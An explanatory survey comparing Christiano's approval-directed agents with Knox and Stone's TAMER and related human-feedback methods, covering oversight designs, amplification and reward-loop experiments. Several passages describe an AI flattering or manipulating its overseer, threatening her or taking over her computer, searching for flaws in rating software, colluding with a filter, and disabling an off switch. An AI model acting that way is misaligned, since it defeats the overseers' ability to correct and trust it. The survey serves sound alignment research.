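This seems right for an overseer who is merely careless. It is less convincing when Arthur compares a very large number of actions, because the action with the highest estimate may be one that Arthur overrates. A version of this problem occurred in the 2017 experiments, where agents found behaviour that their reward models overrated. Arthur does not plan ahead for later ratings, so it is less able to build a long strategy around such a mistake, but a single badly chosen action can still do a lot of damage.

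Christiano describes one way a mistake could lead to deliberate deception. Suppose the designers' description of Hugh, the intended overseer, accidentally picks out someone else who is intelligent and wants to keep his influence. This person would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the error and fix it. Arthur, the agent, would then behave well until it no longer had to. Christiano considers this unlikely, since a faulty description of Hugh would probably not pick out another mind as capable as his.

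### Scaling up the overseer and the agent together

Approval-direction works best with a very smart overseer. *Approval-directed bootstrapping* (Christiano, 2014) explains how one might be obtained. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent that has to decide quickly. The smarter agent can then oversee an even smarter one, and so on up to the limit of the available technology.

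In practice, Hugh can get this effect by consulting Arthur when he rates Arthur's proposals. Each time Arthur proposes an action, the program has some chance of asking Hugh for a rating, and Arthur learns from these ratings to predict how Hugh would rate other actions. At first Arthur has learned too little to help much. As it improves, its help lets Hugh give better ratings, which Arthur then learns from.

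Each overseer must approve of handing over to a more capable one and be able to tell a real improvement from an apparent one. Gradual change makes this easier, since small changes are more predictable and the overseer has more capable help with each successive change. But every overseer could still miss the same error and pass it on.

Christiano later developed this idea into a family of training methods called amplification. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates those methods from the older intuition that an agent could, for example, avoid lying because its supervisors would not want it to lie. A reader may doubt that amplification can build such an agent and still think that building one would be good.

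### Crossing a bridge

Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh turns his opinions into numbers. If Arthur could predict Hugh's answers exactly, Hugh could give the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, and Arthur would do exactly what Hugh would have told it to do. But Arthur will usually be uncertain, and Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show how this rule can then go wrong.

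Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and it also thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose waiting would delay Arthur only a little, so a 1 per cent risk is not worth taking. The table compares the simple rule with two alternatives that Christiano proposes. The numbers in the last row are invented.

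| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for waiting | What Arthur does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 | Waits |
| By results: 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting, 0 for a collapse | 0.99 | 0.995 | Waits |

Under the simple rule, Arthur takes the action most likely to be best, even if a mistake would be terrible. Hugh's superior knowledge makes this worse, because Arthur expects him to know that the bridge is safe and therefore to approve of crossing, even though Arthur can't rule out a collapse.

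Hugh can correct this by rating decisions on the information Arthur had, giving a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, but he then has to understand what Arthur is thinking. If he instead rates by results, he has to make fine distinctions. In this example, Arthur waits only if waiting gets a rating above 0.99, so the penalty for needless caution must be less than a hundredth of the penalty for a collapse. Christiano suggests Hugh should probably do both.

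### Learning approval from examples

A system that shares our language can interpret a question about Hugh's considered opinion. At the other extreme, Christiano imagines a system that understands only precise mathematical statements, so someone would have to define approval as a computation. He also describes a system that can learn only from labelled examples, so approval has to come entirely from Hugh's ratings. This is much closer to how machine learning works in practice.

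At each time step T, this version of Arthur does the following:

1. It predicts approval_T(a), the rating for each available action a at this step, and takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. It records what its sensors observe next.
3. If Hugh chooses to enter a rating, it adds that rating to its data. Hugh may rate any action at any time step, including one that Arthur did not take.
4. It updates its predictions.

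A clever enough Arthur would learn that "approval" means whatever Hugh eventually enters. AIXI learns the same thing about reward and then manipulates the source of the reward. Christiano claims that "unlike AIXI, Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", and other researchers later tested this claim.

The claim depends on how Arthur compares actions. An action can affect Hugh's rating in two ways, by giving him something different to rate and by changing how he rates. AIXI takes both effects into account, whereas Arthur is supposed to consider only the difference between the actions. In Christiano's example, action X would raise all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose X is flattery and Y is honest work, with these ratings:

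| | Rating for flattery | Rating for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh before flattery | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hugh after flattery | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximizes the rating it actually receives chooses flattery, because a flattered Hugh would rate flattery 0.7, while an unflattered Hugh would rate honest work 0.6. Arthur compares both actions under the same expectations about Hugh. Honest work has the higher rating whether or not Arthur expects Hugh to be flattered, so Arthur chooses honest work.

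The example is favourable because flattery never changes which action Hugh prefers. Suppose instead that an action could make Hugh approve of it. If Arthur expected to take that action, it would expect the changed Hugh to do the rating, and the action would look best. Christiano notes that Arthur's predictions about Hugh depend on its predictions about itself, so the rule does not always determine which action Arthur will take.

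He also warned that someone other than Hugh might enter false ratings, which could influence Arthur as soon as it expected them. He thought this version was promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high. Another of his three main concerns was whether examples alone can define approval or whether the agent must already share some vocabulary with its programmers. He was cautiously optimistic about this too.

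### A design that someone could program

*Concrete approval-directed agents* replaces the hypothetical Hugh with a real operator who reviews a small random share of actions. In this design, a learning program called A proposes actions, and a second, called B, looks for faults in them.

1. The program asks A for an action. With a probability of 99 per cent, it takes that action without any review.
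2. Otherwise, it asks B whether to challenge the action. If B does not, the program takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B does challenge it, a human operator examines the proposal. She can use as many other approval-directed agents as she needs to find and weigh up its faults.
4. She scores A from −1 to 1 according to whether the proposal seems good, and scores B in the same way according to whether the challenge was appropriate. (The detailed version of the procedure uses only −1 and 1.)
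5. The program discards the challenged action and asks A for another.

B scores 0 for staying silent. If the operator has probability p of agreeing with a challenge, B's expected score for challenging is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is above 0 only when p is above one half, so B should challenge whenever it thinks the operator will probably agree. The operator then spends her time mainly on proposals that B considers bad.

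A produces its proposal before the program decides whether to review it, so it cannot behave well only when reviewed. It learns to propose whatever would score best if the operator did examine it. But 99 per cent of bad proposals would be carried out without review. The reviews train A but can't be relied on to stop a particular disaster, so a catastrophic action could happen before the operator had a chance to score one like it. The agents that assist the operator work more cautiously and give B a chance to challenge every action.

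Christiano would consider approval-direction a success if it could do anything a goal-directed system could do, at not much more than the same cost and in a way the operator was happy with. He bases the design on three hopes:

- *Explicability*: AI systems can learn to explain their choices nearly as well as they make them, and the explanations are rigorous enough to separate good choices from bad ones.
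- *Efficacy*: with help from other approval-directed agents, the operator can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are.
- *Soundness*: A cannot learn to get good scores by undermining the evaluation.

Even simple machines are hard to make explicable. Engineers can train a drone by rewarding it for flying well, but building one that can explain why a particular motor adjustment was right is much harder. Christiano acknowledged that the design would not match the best existing methods in most domains, although someone could write most of the code immediately.

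Soundness is harder to check. The program never carries out a challenged action, so A gains nothing in that round from an action that would seize the controls. However, A might find a proposal that distorts the operator's judgement when she merely reads it. B or another assistant may expose a deception, but if A threatens her or takes over her computer, she may register approval before B can respond. Christiano says some AI safety researchers regard this incentive to manipulate the operator as a reason to reject the approach. He had earlier proposed a slightly less intelligent program to filter what A and B showed her, but dropped it because A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter. He said this might be a sign of more bad surprises to come.

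### Rating the reasoning as well as the action

Even if Arthur chooses its actions by the ratings it expects from Hugh, it might predict those ratings in a goal-directed way, for example by running a calculation because the result will improve its predictions. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent that didn't rely on goal-directed behaviour internally.

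He proposes applying the same rule to the reasoning. Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly, not because the calculation serves some further goal. *Abstract approval-direction* contrasts two ways to organise this. An agent can choose every internal step to maximise V(a), the approval its final action will receive, or it can use a separate approval function, Vᵢ, for each internal decision i to rank the possible steps at that point.

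The choice matters when Hugh's ratings contain errors. Suppose a flaw in the rating software would let an agent give itself the highest rating. An agent that chooses every step of its reasoning to maximise V(a) has a reason to search for that flaw. If Arthur instead takes only the steps Hugh would approve of, Arthur does not begin the search, because Hugh would disapprove of it. Christiano therefore thinks an internally approval-directed agent may serve Hugh better than one that maximises his approval. But this requires that Hugh, or a good model of him, can tell what each step of reasoning is for.

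An approval-directed agent cannot choose every step by predicting whether Hugh would approve, because the prediction itself takes many steps. At the lowest level, a computer moves data from one register to another because the program contains that instruction. Christiano points out that goal-directed agents also run on instructions and rules of thumb that their designers chose because they seemed useful. He thinks designers should apply approval at the lowest level where it still makes sense.

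Neural networks make this hard because standard training adjusts a network's internal weights according to how good its output is, and nobody rates the steps in between. Christiano suggests that this training could be seen as a crude estimate of how internal steps contribute to approved actions. If the estimate is too crude, the network may still end up organised around maximising V(a). In 2014 he doubted that a search judging agents only by their behaviour could produce an approval-directed one, partly because an agent that earns approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later changed his mind and thought that ordinary neural-network training could probably do it. He still had no theory of how a system made of approval-directed parts would behave as a whole, and was not sure that a tidy one existed.

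## How the two lines of work compare and where they met

Knox and Stone's rule of 2008 and Christiano's of 2014 look almost the same on paper. A TAMER agent in state s takes the action with the highest value of

Ĥ(s,a)

where Ĥ is the feedback it predicts from its trainer. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, takes the action with the highest value of

E[V(a)]

where V(a) is the rating Hugh would give on reflection. The E makes little difference. TAMER moves its prediction a small step towards each signal, so if a trainer's signals for an action vary, the prediction ends up near their average, which is also an expected rating. Neither agent adds up ratings over time, because the person has already counted the action's consequences in each one.

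The agents differ in which judgement they predict. Suppose a cleaning robot can either put litter in a bin or, more quickly, sweep it under a rug. A trainer watching from the doorway sees a clean floor sooner when the robot uses the rug, and so gives stronger positive feedback. TAMER correctly predicts this and keeps using the rug. Arthur has to predict what Hugh would think if he understood the situation and had a few hours to consider it, during which he would have looked under the rug.

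Much of this difference disappears once someone has to build Arthur. In the version that learns only from examples, Arthur's data are the ratings Hugh has actually entered. If Hugh judges from the doorway too, Arthur will learn what TAMER learns. The remaining difference is that Hugh can rate any action at any time, including one Arthur never took, while TAMER credits each signal to something the agent has just done.

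Christiano's most down-to-earth example in *Approval directed agents* is also close to TAMER. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a crude rule of thumb. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his label, and let the model choose a method or ask him for more examples. This is supervised learning from a person's judgement of single decisions. (Strictly, his labels name the right action instead of rating one, so they are closer to instructions than to evaluative feedback.)

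Knox and Stone needed the model only to rank the actions in each state correctly, whereas Christiano wanted Hugh to choose the size of his ratings with care. But size also matters in TAMER when the agent cannot tell two situations apart, which must often happen to a Tetris player that represents the board as 22 numbers. Suppose two equally common boards look identical to it, and placement B earns +1 on both. If placement A earns +2 on one board and −4 on the other, its average is −1 and the agent chooses B. If A earns +4 and −1, its average is 1.5 and the agent chooses A. The trainer ranks the placements the same way on each board in both cases, so the agent's choice changes only because of the size of her signals. The example of the bridge that might collapse involves the same problem with higher stakes.

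### What each method assumes

COACH and the 2017 method of learning from comparisons also rely on human judgement, but they make different assumptions about it.

| | TAMER | COACH | Comparisons (2017) | Approval-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the signal means** | How good an action is, counting its consequences | How much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour | Which of two clips contains more reward | How good an action is, counting its consequences |
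| **Actual or hypothetical** | Actual, with a model predicting the rest | Actual | Actual, with a model predicting the rest | Hypothetical in the 2014 rule; actual for a small sample in the concrete design |
| **When the person judges** | Just after the action | Just after the action | Afterwards, from recordings | Before the action in the concrete design; at any time when learning from examples |
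| **Time to think** | Under a second in Mountain Car, a few seconds in Bowling | About a reaction time with the robot | 3 to 5 seconds | A few hours, or hypothetically much longer |
| **How far the agent looks ahead** | To the next rating | No planning; a trace credits recent actions | Many steps, with γ at 0.99 or 0.995 | To the next rating |
| **Who judges** | Volunteers, some without technical training | Ordinary owners in principle; a developer in the robot test | Mostly contractors with a short task description | An overseer, perhaps with assistants, computers or the agent's own help |
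| **Main purpose** | Letting people teach agents quickly | Letting people teach agents in the way they naturally give feedback | Training agents on hard tasks with no written reward | Keeping very capable AI under human direction |

Under these assumptions, TAMER is closer to approval-direction than the 2017 method, although Christiano worked on the latter. The 2017 agents choose the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward, which makes them goal-directed in the sense of the 2014 essay, even though the goal comes from people.

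The difference in purpose explains most of the other differences. If TAMER fails, a Tetris game ends early, so a volunteer's quick judgement is good enough. Christiano was concerned with much larger failures. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he imagined a society that has handed most of its thinking to machines with the wrong aims, and compared it to having ten bad employees for every human being. People might then be unable to take the work back. Overseers of such machines need more than a few seconds to judge a decision, and have to deal with decisions they could not have made themselves. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano also asks, as nobody needed to for a Tetris player, whether a method is "scalable", meaning that AI systems become reliably more helpful as they become more capable.

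The two groups also made their agents myopic for different reasons. Knox and Stone wanted to avoid the slow process of credit assignment, while Christiano wanted to avoid giving the agent a long-term goal that it would have reason to defend against its owners. These reasons are independent, so the two groups could easily have arrived at the same rule separately.

### Where approval-direction came from

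Christiano does not mention TAMER or Knox in the 2014 essay. The related idea he names is *indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. For example, one might tell a powerful machine to pursue whatever people would want after long reflection. Christiano thought the most credible proposals for a powerful agent's goals were of this kind, but that an overseer who evaluates outcomes would have to be able, in principle, to judge the entire future of the universe. Because of this practical difficulty, he proposed starting with simple agents and overseers and improving both together. Christiano therefore began with the problem of how to state a goal for a superintelligent machine, while Knox and Stone began with a person who wants to teach a robot but cannot program.

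Christiano's own classification of the idea fits this origin. In a later post on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, he groups approval-directed agents with two other kinds of agent, one that imitates what its user would tell it to do and one that works out which action its user would prefer. He calls all three *act-based*, a term he credits to Yudkowsky, because they serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Researchers on interactive learning usually separate ratings from instructions and demonstrations because each calls for a different algorithm, but that difference was secondary for Christiano's purpose.

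Christiano did look to machine learning for ways to reduce the amount of human feedback his proposals needed. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, another of his posts, explains why approval-trained systems cannot share feedback the way many image recognition models share one set of labelled pictures. When people judge a system's own decisions, their feedback mostly applies to that system. A different system would make different decisions and end up in different situations, so it would need new feedback. Christiano thought the amount of feedback required was already an obstacle to experiments with his proposals. He expected a solution to come from research close to existing work on semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels, and active learning, where the program chooses which examples to ask about.

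Christiano's citations cannot prove that he was unaware of TAMER in 2014, because people read papers they do not cite and blog posts rarely have full bibliographies. But the sources he does name are enough to explain the proposal, and the rule is simple enough for two people to find independently. A film service uses much the same rule when it recommends the film it expects a viewer to rate most highly.

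### From considered approval to sparse labels

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) turned several worries about advanced AI into problems that researchers could study with existing systems. Christiano was one of its six authors. One of the problems is *scalable oversight*, or how to train an agent when checking its work properly is too expensive to do often.

Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers might want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Hugh gets a few hours to answer a very similar question, except that he rates an action rather than a result. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so designers use signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is dirt on the floor. A robot that learns only from those signs has an incentive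 to hide dirt under the rug.

The paper's main suggestion is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of time steps or attempts, but its designers judge it on all of them. A footnote credits much of the discussion to an informal essay on Christiano's blog, AI Control. With the cleaning robot, it would work roughly like this:

1. A person occasionally makes a detailed evaluation, which is the true reward.
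2. The robot learns that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts that evaluation.
3. It then learns that visible dirt is a still cheaper predictor, and how far to trust it.
4. It uses these predictors to learn from all the cleaning that nobody evaluated.

Amodei and colleagues think that a reliable but rare measure of approval might even encourage the robot to be open with its user. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the user look pleased without improving the detailed evaluation, so the user's expression stops being a useful guide to the reward and the robot loses feedback that is easy to get. The paper does not test this argument, which also requires the detailed evaluation to be thorough enough to find the mess.

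For step 4, Amodei and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the reward and applying it to everything without a label. TAMER had already trained a model to predict human feedback in 2008, so it would have been natural to cite it here. They instead cite *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel and colleagues, 2014) as a version with direct human feedback, and their references list nothing by Knox. This suggests that TAMER was not prominent in their thinking, though a paper covering five broad problems has to leave things out.

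Their proposed experiments are the strongest evidence that Christiano's safety writing influenced the 2017 paper. The experiments start with simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in only a random tenth of the attempts, and then move to Atari games. Next are tasks with more complicated rewards, perhaps robot locomotion, where a person could supply the reward if the agent learned from few enough examples. A year later, Amodei, Christiano and their coauthors trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons.

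### What the 2017 authors owed to each side

Christiano and colleagues cite work from both traditions, but for different purposes. Their introduction connects the research to recent concerns that AI systems' objectives may not match human values, citing Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems*. At the end, they hope that learning a task from human preferences will eventually be no harder than learning it from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems can serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". This is a safety motive, though a more general one than approval-direction. They do not cite Christiano's posts on that proposal. They call the person who compares clips a "human overseer", and "overseer" is Christiano's word for Hugh, but the word is common enough that this is only weak evidence of a connection.

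They also had a practical motive. In the accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences*, Amodei, Christiano and Ray print a reward function they had written by hand for the backflip. It combines the robot's rotation, height, backward movement and joint actions, and the flip it produced was much less elegant than the one trained from human feedback. They thought feedback could often specify a goal faster and more intuitively than a formula. Knox and Stone had argued for feedback on similar grounds.

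Christiano and colleagues follow the "same basic approach" as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's preference learning, and ask for comparisons in the way Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did. They credit neither TAMER nor approval-direction for the method itself. Their main change to Akrour's approach was to show people short clips instead of whole attempts. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time.

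Christiano and his co-authors describe the algorithms of Knox, MacGlashan and Pilarski as "less similar" to their own. This seems fair, since TAMER's agents are myopic, and COACH and Pilarski's prosthesis controller learn only with a trainer present. Christiano therefore knew about TAMER by 2017, and he and his co-authors regarded it as related work on simpler problems.

People from both lines of work also read drafts of the paper. The acknowledgements thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had worked on inferring reward functions from scores, and Laurent Orseau, Victoria Krakovna and Owain Evans, who worked on AI safety.

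### Two kinds of sparse review

The concrete approval-directed design carries out 99 per cent of actions without review, and the 2017 agents received human feedback on less than 1 per cent of their experience. Both use little human attention because it is scarce, but they use it for different purposes.

In the concrete design, a challenge stops an action before it happens, and the operator can examine the action for as long as she needs. A 2017 rater spent a few seconds on two clips of what the agent had already done, and her answer could affect only its later behaviour. Christiano's second agent looks for proposals that the operator would reject, whereas the 2017 program selected clips on which its reward models disagreed, so a human would probably not see a clip that all the models scored too highly.

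The two approaches also handle unreviewed cases differently. Christiano's proposing agent has to act as if a review might follow, whereas the 2017 agents learned from the reward model's score for every step, even when the score was wrong.

The 2017 experiments kept the infrequent human judgement of the earlier safety proposals but left out long reflection. They showed that a small amount of feedback can teach an agent a lot when a rater can see at a glance which clip is better. Raters had four seconds to judge, too little time to look for hidden problems, so the experiments did not test the more ambitious hope in *Concrete Problems* that a few thorough evaluations would discourage an agent from deceiving people.

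### Safety researchers take up TAMER

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly brings the two lines of work together. Three of its authors, Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, had also worked on the 2017 paper. The 2018 paper proposes to scale up the 2017 approach by training agents that help people evaluate the next generation of agents. One alternative it discusses is "myopic reinforcement learning", with TAMER and COACH as the two main algorithms.

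Leike and colleagues see a possible safety advantage in myopia. An agent might disable its off switch or break out of a restricted environment to gain more reward later, and an agent that optimizes only for the present step has less reason to do so. Knox and Stone had already made TAMER myopic, but to speed up learning. Leike and colleagues also suggest that myopic agents could serve as building blocks for amplification, Christiano's later family of training methods.

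Leike and colleagues still preferred reward modelling because a TAMER or COACH trainer has to work out which actions lead to a good result. This limits how inventive the agent can be and leaves the trainer responsible for preventing long-term harm. They write that this kind of feedback requires the user to know how to produce nearly optimal behaviour, but also that a person could teach a backflip without being able to do one. These statements are consistent if the first is about knowledge and the second is about physical ability. For example, a gymnastics coach may be too old to do a backflip but still has to know when the gymnast should tuck.

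Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) combined the two lines in one algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They build explicitly on three of Christiano's posts, from 2014 to 2016, and thank him for extensive discussions. They define approval as a rating that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, and they compare it to Knox and Stone's kind of feedback. In their view, approval only has to rank actions correctly, whereas Knox and Stone's trainer estimates a total future reward. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because Knox and Stone also wanted only the correct ranking within each state. Uesato and colleagues also cite Knox and Stone for the ordinary approval agents they compare with their own method.

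They also credit TAMER and COACH with first showing that approval is a practical form of feedback. This is the clearest acknowledgement of the older work, but the COACH they cite is Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's corrective method, in which a person signals "more" or "less". They seem to have confused two methods with the same name. They describe Deep COACH as building on the algorithm they cite, but it extends MacGlashan's COACH, which is missing from their references. This does not affect the credit to TAMER. MacGlashan's COACH also asks people to judge actions, but it came nine years after TAMER, so it could not have been first.

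The older experiments bear on a problem that Uesato and colleagues leave open. An agent will always make some mistakes, so the best action now may depend on what it is likely to get wrong later. A learner driver might do better on a slow road than on a motorway that would suit an expert. Approval should therefore ideally reflect the agent's current abilities and change as it learns, but Uesato and colleagues suspect that people would find this unnatural. Without being asked to, MacGlashan's participants rated the same step by a virtual dog differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. This suggests that a shifting standard may come more naturally to people than a fixed one, though it does not show that they can work out what a learner will do next.

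### Was TAMER a precursor?

TAMER came six years before approval-direction and chooses actions by a very similar rule. In that sense it is a precursor, especially of the version of Arthur that learns from examples. The Tetris and Mountain Car experiments give some evidence of how such an agent behaves when real people train it.

The record gives no reason to believe that Christiano got the idea from TAMER, though "precursor" may also suggest this. He presents approval-direction as a response to problems in specifying the goals of very powerful machines. The 2017 method did not descend directly from TAMER either, since the paper introducing it names other work as its model. TAMER's influence on safety research is clear only later, when Leike and colleagues considered it as an alternative and Uesato and colleagues used it as a starting point.

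By then, influence also ran in the other direction. In 2022, Knox and his colleagues proposed that people choose between clips by regret, revising the assumption about human choices that Christiano and colleagues had used in 2017.

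## How far ahead the agent should look

A TAMER agent and Christiano's Arthur consider only the next judgement, while agents trained from comparisons add up predicted rewards over many steps. An agent that adds up a person's praise may get more of it by never reaching the goal, as the corridor robot does when its trainer praises each correct step. Punishing the wrong steps does not always prevent this.

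Suppose the corridor robot starts three steps from the door, and the run ends when it gets there. Its trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. A myopic robot learns the right behaviour from this, because in every cell a step forward earns more than a step back. With γ at 0.9, walking straight to the door is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

If the robot steps forward and back forever instead, it collects

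1 − 0.45 + 0.81 − 0.36 + … ≈ 2.89

Pacing is therefore worth more than arriving, although the trainer punishes every other step. (The robot does better still if it takes two steps forward and then paces just short of the door, which is worth about 3.61.)

The trainer could offer a larger reward for the last step. In the cell next to the door, turning back to pace is worth (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²), so the reward would have to exceed about 2.1 if γ is 0.9 and about 24.6 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 1, no reward is large enough, because the pacing robot's total grows without limit. She could instead punish each step back by a full point. But both remedies require her to think about how the robot adds up her signals, when she may only have meant to tell it which steps were right.

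### What praise does to a far-sighted agent

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), called this the "positive circuits" problem and predicted that it would be common because people praise so much. Of 46 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total. Those 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game.

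Knox and Stone were the first to point out that everyone who had trained agents with human feedback had used heavier discounting than is usual for programmed rewards, where γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot's γ was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75. Pilarski's prosthesis controller also discounted heavily. Its γ was 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its full value.

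To test the prediction, Knox and Stone took the reward models that TAMER had learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers and gave each one to a reinforcement learning agent, with 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps. All 19 agents ended with the worst possible score when γ was 1, and 18 did when γ was 0.99, which means the car had stopped reaching the goal. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per attempt with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ at 1, and each was driving in a loop.

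These trainers had taught a myopic agent, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) therefore describes an experiment in which people trained far-sighted agents directly. Participants from Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The robot learned to predict feedback as TAMER does, but it chose its actions by value iteration, a method that works out the long-run value of every cell. It did this about 40 times between steps, so it nearly always acted on the best plan for the feedback it had received, and any failure could be traced to what it was trying to maximise.

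Each participant trained a robot with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Among the 42 people whose data Knox and Stone kept, success fell as γ rose. The difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance. In 35 of the 42 reward models, at least one loop earned more praise than punishment.

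Some trainers adapted their feedback. Everyone with a myopic robot gave more praise than criticism, but most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism. One participant, whose robot had γ at 0.9, reported that it hardly responded to rewards and that only punishment worked. Even so, half of the mostly critical trainers created a loop that gave the robot more reward than punishment. Avoiding such loops by instinct seems hard, even for people who can see that something is wrong.

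### Letting the rewards continue

Pacing gives a higher return than walking to the door only because reaching the door ends the rewards. If the corridor robot went back to its starting cell after each arrival and continued, walking to the door repeatedly would earn 1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total would be 10, and pacing would no longer be the better choice. Researchers call a task of this kind *continuing*, and one that ends and restarts *episodic*. The 2017 agents were never shown the end of an episode, so they had a similar protection.

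Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task and kept data from 107 people. Robots with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well, and trainers no longer had to be critical to succeed with a far-sighted robot. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) introduced this approach, which they describe as the first to learn successfully from human feedback while giving real weight to the distant future. Knox and Stone's 2015 article reuses material from both earlier papers, so the three papers cover one series of experiments rather than three separate confirmations.

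The far-sighted robots also learned something that the myopic ones did not. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the route and placed each of them in ten cells away from it. Of the 19 with γ at 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. They then blocked the shortest route two cells below the water. Nine of those 19 robots found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ at 0.9 and none with a lower γ. The far-sighted robots had apparently learned where to go, while most of the others had only learned a sequence of moves. (Robots with different discount factors had also explored different parts of the grid, which may explain some of the first result.)

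However, this success depended on the robot recalculating the value of every cell, which is feasible with 30 cells but not in most real tasks. Knox and Stone tried a planner that concentrated on places the robot could soon reach, as most practical algorithms do. With γ at 0.99, the typical robot took 250 steps instead of 70 to first find the water. Praise was again the likely cause. Cells near the robot gained high values from the trainer's encouragement, while distant cells kept their starting value of 0, so the robot stayed where it had already earned praise. The trainer also could not praise it for approaching the water if it never went near it.

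Another experiment added a pit that sent the robot back to the start. The full planner with the continuing task again did best. In the episodic version, the weaker planner did better than the full planner on some measures, probably because it was worse at finding the loops that accumulated reward. Knox and Stone concluded that designers should use myopic learning for practical applications and treat far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

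### Do people mean praise as an incentive?

Knox and Stone's trainers were reacting to their robots, so their feedback mixed what they wanted to say with attempts to fix a misbehaving robot. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) looked more closely at what people intend. A parent who gives a child a sticker for using the toilet may hope that the child will want more stickers, or may just mean "that was right". If trainers think of rewards as incentives, they should avoid creating loops that a learner could exploit, but they have no reason to worry about loops if they use rewards to communicate.

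The experiment used a yard of nine tiles. A path led along two sides to a house, and dogs had to stay out of the garden. Thirty-nine people watched 24 virtual dogs take one step each, covering every possible move, and rated each step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Ho and colleagues then added up the ratings for a dog that walked most of the path, cut back through the garden and started again. The total for this six-step loop averaged +1.20 and was positive under the ratings of 36 of the 39 participants.

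About nine in ten participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so a belief that dogs ignore the future does not explain why they overlooked the loop. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), a longer article using the same data, Ho, Cushman and colleagues also checked whether the mixture of treats and verbal praise had confused people. One group of 40 used a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and another 40 used only scolding and praise. Ratings from 36 people in one group and 35 in the other created profitable loops.

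The results were less clear when people trained one dog over time. The dog followed a script in which it gradually improved, and on the eighth day it walked the six-step loop. The loop still earned a positive total from 24 of 37 participants, with an average of +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the average total fell to 0.19, which is not reliably different from 0. People still rewarded correct steps along the path, but less than before. This fits COACH's account of feedback, in which praise fades as a learner improves. Experienced trainers may therefore eventually remove a loop without intending to, though Ho and colleagues tested only this one, and others may have remained.

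In a final set of experiments, participants trained programs that learned from their feedback, some by maximising reward and others by inferring which actions the trainer considered correct. Ho and colleagues concluded from all three sets that people are strongly biased towards using rewards to communicate.

If praise means "that step was right", an agent has no reason to add it up, and TAMER's rule is a sensible way to use it. But a myopic agent may still misunderstand its trainer. In the experiment with single steps, 16 of the 39 participants mostly rewarded dogs for being on the path, even when the dogs were walking away from the house. A myopic dog trained this way would stay out of the garden but might never reach the house, since a step in either direction along the path earns the same reward. A far-sighted dog would do no better, because it could collect rewards by walking up and down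 the path. These trainers may have planned to teach the path first and the direction later, or they may have expected the dog to understand more than either kind of agent can.

### Who has to think ahead

A myopic agent avoids loops by leaving all the planning to its trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, write that the trainer "must micromanage the agent's behavior". She has to know a good route, correct the agent whenever it strays, and teach it another route if someone blocks the first. A far-sighted agent could learn from much simpler feedback, such as a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and might find a route she didn't know. Knox and colleagues therefore describe far-sighted learning as easier on the trainer when it works, but harder to design.

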